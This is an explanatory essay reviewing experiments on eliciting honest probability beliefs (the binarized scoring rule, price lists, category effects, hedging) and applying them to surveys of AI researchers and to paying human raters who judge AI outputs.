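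Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested the binarized rule on questions with the answer shown on the screen. In each of ten rounds, students at a Pittsburgh laboratory read the probability that a random draw would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example 3 in 10. They were then asked to report that probability, and repeating the number maximised their chance of winning an $8 prize.

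The researchers told all participants that an accurate report gave the best chance of winning, but varied what else they told them:

- **Full details:** the exact chance of winning for any report under consideration, and feedback after each round.
- **Calculator:** full details, plus a tool for working out the overall chance of winning.
- **Description:** a short account of the procedure in words, without figures on the chances.
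- **No details:** nothing more.

In the table, a false report is any report that differs from the stated chance. The last two columns leave out rounds in which the stated chance was 50 percent.

| Group | False reports, all rounds | False reports, other chances | Moved towards 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full details | 41.5% | 52.8% | 28.3% |
| Calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% | 16.9% |
| Description | 24.5% | 27.8% | 10.8% |
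| No details | 21.7% | 20.3% | 5.8% |

Information about the incentives nearly doubled the rate of false reports. Most of the additional false reports moved towards the middle of the scale. The share that moved towards the nearer end rose only from 11 to 17 percent. Half the participants without details of the incentives reported correctly in every round, compared with 15 percent of those with full details.

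Danz and colleagues call a mechanism behaviourally incentive compatible if its incentives encourage honesty in practice as well as in theory. They set two minimum conditions for this. The first is that telling people about the incentives should make them more honest, and the binarized rule fails it. The second is that most people should choose the best payment when they see only the payments. To test this, they showed 162 people a list of paired chances like those above, without asking for a belief. Most didn't choose the pair with the highest overall chance of winning, and many preferred a pair with more equal chances.

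The table of winning chances may explain why participants misreported. Lowering a report from a true 0.8 to 0.7 adds 15 percentage points to the chance of winning in the unlikely case and subtracts only 5 in the likely one. The average loss is one percentage point, or 8 cents on an $8 prize. Some participants said they stayed at 50 percent because it gave them a 75 percent chance of winning whichever urn came up. Participants' measured attitudes to risk didn't predict who would misreport.

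The calculator gives a rough idea of how much of this was confusion. Danz and colleagues attribute 38 percent of the false reports in the full-details group (again leaving out the 50 percent rounds) to the task itself, because that share also occurred without the details. They attribute about 25 percent to difficulty combining the two chances, because the calculator removed those false reports. The remaining 37 percent came from something else about the incentives, such as a wish to do reasonably well in either case.

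Another group received no details at the start and saw its chances of winning only as feedback after each round. False reports rose from 22 percent in the first two rounds to 34 percent in the last two. In those last two rounds, 28 percent of reports on chances other than 50 percent moved towards the nearer end of the scale and only 9 percent towards the middle. Danz and colleagues describe the rise as growing bias towards the centre, which fits their own figures badly.

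Biased reports can hide real differences between groups. In a further experiment, participants solved sums and then stated their chance of having come first in a group of four. Without details, men's reports were 15 percentage points higher than women's after allowing for performance. With details, the gap was 4 points and no longer statistically significant. But the two samples had only 74 and 68 people, and the difference between the gaps is about 1.4 standard errors, so chance could explain it.

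### The rule or the screen?

Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) reanalysed the original data and confirmed the bias towards the centre. This makes an error in the original analysis less likely but adds no new participants. Lehmann (2025), in *Replication*, planned to ask 140 people at a conference about the odds in the UK National Lottery, with and without details of the rule, but the final sample was eight people.

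A new study from Ohio State University, Healy and Kagel's *Testing Elicitation Mechanisms via Team Chat*, suggests the opposite. Participants answered questions alone and in teams of two. Teammates had to agree on a number by text chat, so the researchers could read what each team believed and whether it deliberately reported something else. They compared the binarized rule with a price list and with telling participants, without details, that honest answers were in their interest.

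A price list has 100 rows. In row 60, for example, the respondent chooses between $8 if the event happens and a 60 percent chance of $8. The respondent picks the row at which to switch from the event to the lottery, and the computer then carries out the choice in one random row. Someone who believes 0.8 should switch at row 80, since switching anywhere else means taking the worse option in some rows. Respondents don't have to combine a belief with two different chances of winning, as they do under the binarized rule, but the penalty for error is half as large as under that rule. Someone who believes 0.8 but switches at row 70 lowers their overall chance of winning by half a percentage point.

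The table shows how often the teams gave a wrong answer.

| Question | Binarized rule | Price list | No details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar with 12 red marbles out of 20 | 0.0% | 5.2% | 3.6% |
| Coin flip | 6.9% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Updating a probability after one clue | 59.5% | 54.1% | 73.1% |
| Updating a probability after two clues | 94.7% | 93.5% | 100% |

Nearly everyone answered the easy questions correctly under all three methods. Most teams got the hard ones wrong, and their chats suggest that they were confused rather than scheming. Of the 61 teams under each paid rule, 8 under the binarized rule and 3 under the price list reported something other than their stated belief at least once.

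Healy and Kagel also tested the improper linear score, converted into chances of winning. For the jar question, a report of 100 percent gave the best chance of winning, yet 90 percent of individuals and all 30 teams gave the honest answer of 60 percent. Participants weren't told which report was best, and few worked it out. Healy and Kagel suggest that people dislike lying and aren't very sensitive to incentives. If so, honest answers under a proper score are only weak evidence that the score caused the honesty.

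They suspect that the Pittsburgh screen caused some of the disagreement. Participants there clicked on a slider, which makes exact answers harder, while those in Ohio typed a number. The payment figures may also have distracted the Pittsburgh participants from the stated probability. Imprecise clicks can't be the whole explanation, because the group without details also used the slider, and because Danz and colleagues still found 41 percent false reports when they ignored errors of up to five percentage points and left out the 50 percent rounds. Distraction by the figures fits the results better. If that is the cause, the screen's layout is part of the problem.

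Price lists may also lead people to report falsely. Sun (2022), in *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, studied a closely related mechanism and found that revealing the incentives increased false reports because people misunderstood those incentives. The review *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) concludes that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage honesty.

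Despite their disagreement, the two groups' results support similar practical advice. Healy and Kagel would use a price list, explain it in the instructions, tell people that honesty maximises their expected earnings, and leave the payment details off the decision screen. Danz and colleagues also found that reports were more accurate without the payment details, but they are uncomfortable with leaving them out, because an incentive is meant to influence people who understand it.

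### Answers that depend on the categories

Even respondents who try to be honest may give different probabilities when a researcher divides the possibilities differently. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, asked people how likely they were to rank first in a random group of four. One group split the probability between ranking first and not ranking first, and gave first place 38 percent on average. Another group gave a probability for each of the four ranks, and their average for first place was 22 percent. Both groups had the same proper incentives, without the numerical details that caused trouble in Pittsburgh.

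Zihlmann's explanation is that people mix their belief with a default that treats all the listed categories as equally likely:

report = (1 − α) × belief + α × default

The default is 50 percent with two categories and 25 percent with four. The reports differed by 16 percentage points and the defaults by 25, so α is about 0.64. Solving for the belief gives about 17 percent, so people who looked overconfident in the first version of the question may have been underconfident.

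This calculation forces the two groups' average beliefs to agree, so their agreement doesn't test it. The corrected beliefs also predicted outcomes and the participants' own behaviour more accurately than the original reports did, which is better evidence. The categories also affected bets on sports and the inflation forecasts of 2,477 people in a German central bank survey, so the effect isn't confined to laboratories.

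Rounding is a simpler distortion, and a proper score does little to prevent it. Rounding a probability to the nearest tenth worsens the expected Brier score by at most 0.0025, or 2 cents on an $8 prize. For a rare event, someone who believes 0.001 but reports 0.01 overstates the risk tenfold, yet expects to lose less than a tenth of a cent on the same prize. The log score penalises this error more heavily, but still by only 0.0067 points in expectation.

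### Hedging against another stake

The Pittsburgh participants may have hedged between the two outcomes of a single question. A respondent who already stands to gain or lose money from the event can also use the forecast as insurance. Suppose an engineer thinks her project has a 0.5 chance of success and will earn 1 if it succeeds. A researcher also pays her 1 minus the squared error of her forecast. If she has no other money and her utility is the square root of her total earnings, her best report is 0.41. Compared with reporting 0.5, this pays her more if the project fails, when the researcher's payment is her only income. The outside payment distorts her report only because she is risk-averse.

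The binarized rule solves the ordinary problem of risk aversion but makes this one worse. A prize of 1 is worth more to the engineer if the project has failed, because she then has nothing else, so her best report is 0.29. If she had another 100 in savings, she would report 0.499 under either method. Hedging matters most when the payment for the forecast is large compared with the rest of a person's money, or when people consider only the two payments and ignore their other money.

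Experimenters can prevent hedging between two tasks by paying for only one of them, chosen at random. That doesn't work for stakes they don't control, such as a respondent's job or shares. An employee of an AI company who forecasts the company's progress has such a stake, although a small survey payment gives them little reason to use their forecast as a hedge.

### Flat fees and distant dates

Surveys often pay a fixed fee or nothing, so respondents neither lose money nor directly gain it by misreporting. Healy and Kagel's results with the linear score suggest that most people will still say what they think when the question is easy and they have no strong reason to lie.

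Evidence on whether scoring improves answers is mixed. Healy and Kagel list two earlier comparisons of the quadratic score with unpaid reports. The quadratic score did no better in Offerman and Sonnemans (2004), but it did better in Armantier and Treich (2013). Healy and Kagel also note that unpaid answers tend to be noisier and more often equal to a default such as 50 percent. Danz and colleagues cite three other studies that favour incentives.

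Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared several scored methods with unpaid reports online. According to 190 Research Blog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the theoretical advantages of the scored methods didn't always produce better data. The no-details group in Pittsburgh was still playing for a prize and knew that accuracy improved their chances, so their results aren't evidence for flat fees.

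These results suggest that careless or poorly formed answers are a bigger worry in a survey of AI researchers than widespread deliberate lying. In an anonymous survey of 1,000 people, someone who exaggerates by 50 percentage points to influence policy moves the average by only 0.05 percentage points. But a flat fee pays the same for a ten-second guess as for an hour's thought. According to the University of Queensland's announcement of a talk on Healy and Kagel's experiment, participants often didn't form a precise belief at all. Questions about future AI are much harder than questions about jars.

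The choice of categories may matter even more. If α in Zihlmann's formula is 0.2, a researcher who believes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing some catastrophe would report about 11 percent on a yes-or-no question, but about 3 percent if the catastrophe were one of ten listed outcomes. The formula may not hold for probabilities this close to zero, but survey organisers could check by giving random halves of the sample different lists.

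For questions about dates, *Eliciting subjective real-valued beliefs* (Leo and Stelnicki, 2025) offers a price list that finds points in a respondent's range of expectations. To find the median year for an AI milestone, for example, each row could name a year and offer a choice between a prize if the milestone comes by then and a 50 percent chance of the same prize. The respondent should switch between the two options at the year they think the milestone is equally likely to come before or after.

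Payment still has to wait for the outcome. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an $8 prize in 30 years is worth $1.85 today, so under the binarized rule the cost of misreporting by 0.1 shrinks from 8 cents to 2. The problem is worse for questions about human extinction, because the organiser can pay only if extinction doesn't happen. A forecaster who reports a probability r of extinction collects 1 − r² if humanity survives and nothing otherwise, so she does best by reporting zero whatever she believes.

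The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament avoided waiting for distant questions to resolve by also asking participants to predict one another's forecasts. Organisers can add questions that resolve within a year and score those, which gives respondents a reason to work on the short-term questions, but not necessarily to think as hard about the distant ones.

### Paying people to judge AI outputs

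Raters have to do some work to form a belief about an AI system's answer before they can report one. Payments therefore need to encourage them both to read the answer carefully and to report their belief honestly. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) point out in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* that all proper scores reward honesty, but some reward effort more than others.

In one example, an expert must forecast a biased coin and can flip it beforehand for a cent per flip. The expert initially considers every bias equally likely and is paid $8 for each one-point improvement in Brier score. The first flip raises the expected payment by 22 cents, but the tenth raises it by just over a cent. An eleventh would add less than it costs, so the expert stops after ten.

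A developer can apply a proper scoring rule to raters by using hidden test items. For example, the developer might check a tenth of the AI's answers for correctness, mix these with the others, and score raters only on the probabilities they state for the checked answers. Raters who can't tell which items count have an incentive to be honest and careful on all of them. If the test items are easy to recognise, perhaps because they are unusually clear-cut, raters can be careless with the rest.

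The amounts needed for effort and honesty are very different. Suppose half the AI answers are correct, and a rater who reads carefully can judge any of them with 90 percent confidence.

| | Without reading | After reading, honest | After reading, understated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability of the likelier verdict | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Expected Brier score | −0.25 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

Reading the answer improves a rater's expected score by 0.16. If reading takes 50 cents' worth of time, a point of score must pay about $3.13 on average to make reading worthwhile, or about $31 on the one item in ten that counts toward payment. At that rate, a rater who has read the answer and believes the probability is 0.9 loses only 3 cents on average by stating 0.8.

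Carelessness also shows up in test items much sooner than dishonesty does. The careful rater's advantage over one who always says 0.5 reaches twice its standard error after about nine test items, or 90 items in all. Telling an honest 0.7 from an exaggerated 0.8 takes about 340 test items, or 3,400 items in all.

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) studies how to design scores that reward effort. A developer who mainly wants careful reading could pay 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, without asking for confidence. Reading then raises the expected payment from 0.5 to 0.9, a gain of 0.4 instead of 0.16 with the same maximum payment. But a barely convinced rater gives the same answer as a certain one. Wu and Hartline's scheme for student reviews makes a similar trade-off, with a third option for students who don't know.

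Paying raters for agreeing with each other requires no test items, but it has the usual weaknesses of peer prediction. Raters may all prefer the longer answer, or may not report an error that others are likely to miss.

If a developer scores raters' stated confidence, the laboratory results suggest telling raters that honest reports earn them more, but not showing them the payment table. In Sun's experiment, revealing the incentives increased false reports but didn't change how long people spent on the tasks. Time is an imperfect measure of effort, but this is some evidence that the details of the incentives made reports less accurate without making people work less.

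None of these experiments used AI outputs, so they don't show that these payments would improve the labels used to train a model. In the tasks that required some reasoning, people made many errors whatever the payment rule. In the Pittsburgh experiment, after participants had seen marbles drawn from the urn, 33 percent of reports from the group given full details were more than 15 percentage points from the correct probability, compared with 25 to 28 percent in most of the other groups. For difficult judgements, better training for raters may help more than a better scoring rule.

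Hidden test items also need correct answers. Mathematics problems have them, but there isn't always a correct answer about which of two replies is more helpful. If the developer uses its own preferences as the answer key, the score rewards raters for predicting what the developer would choose.
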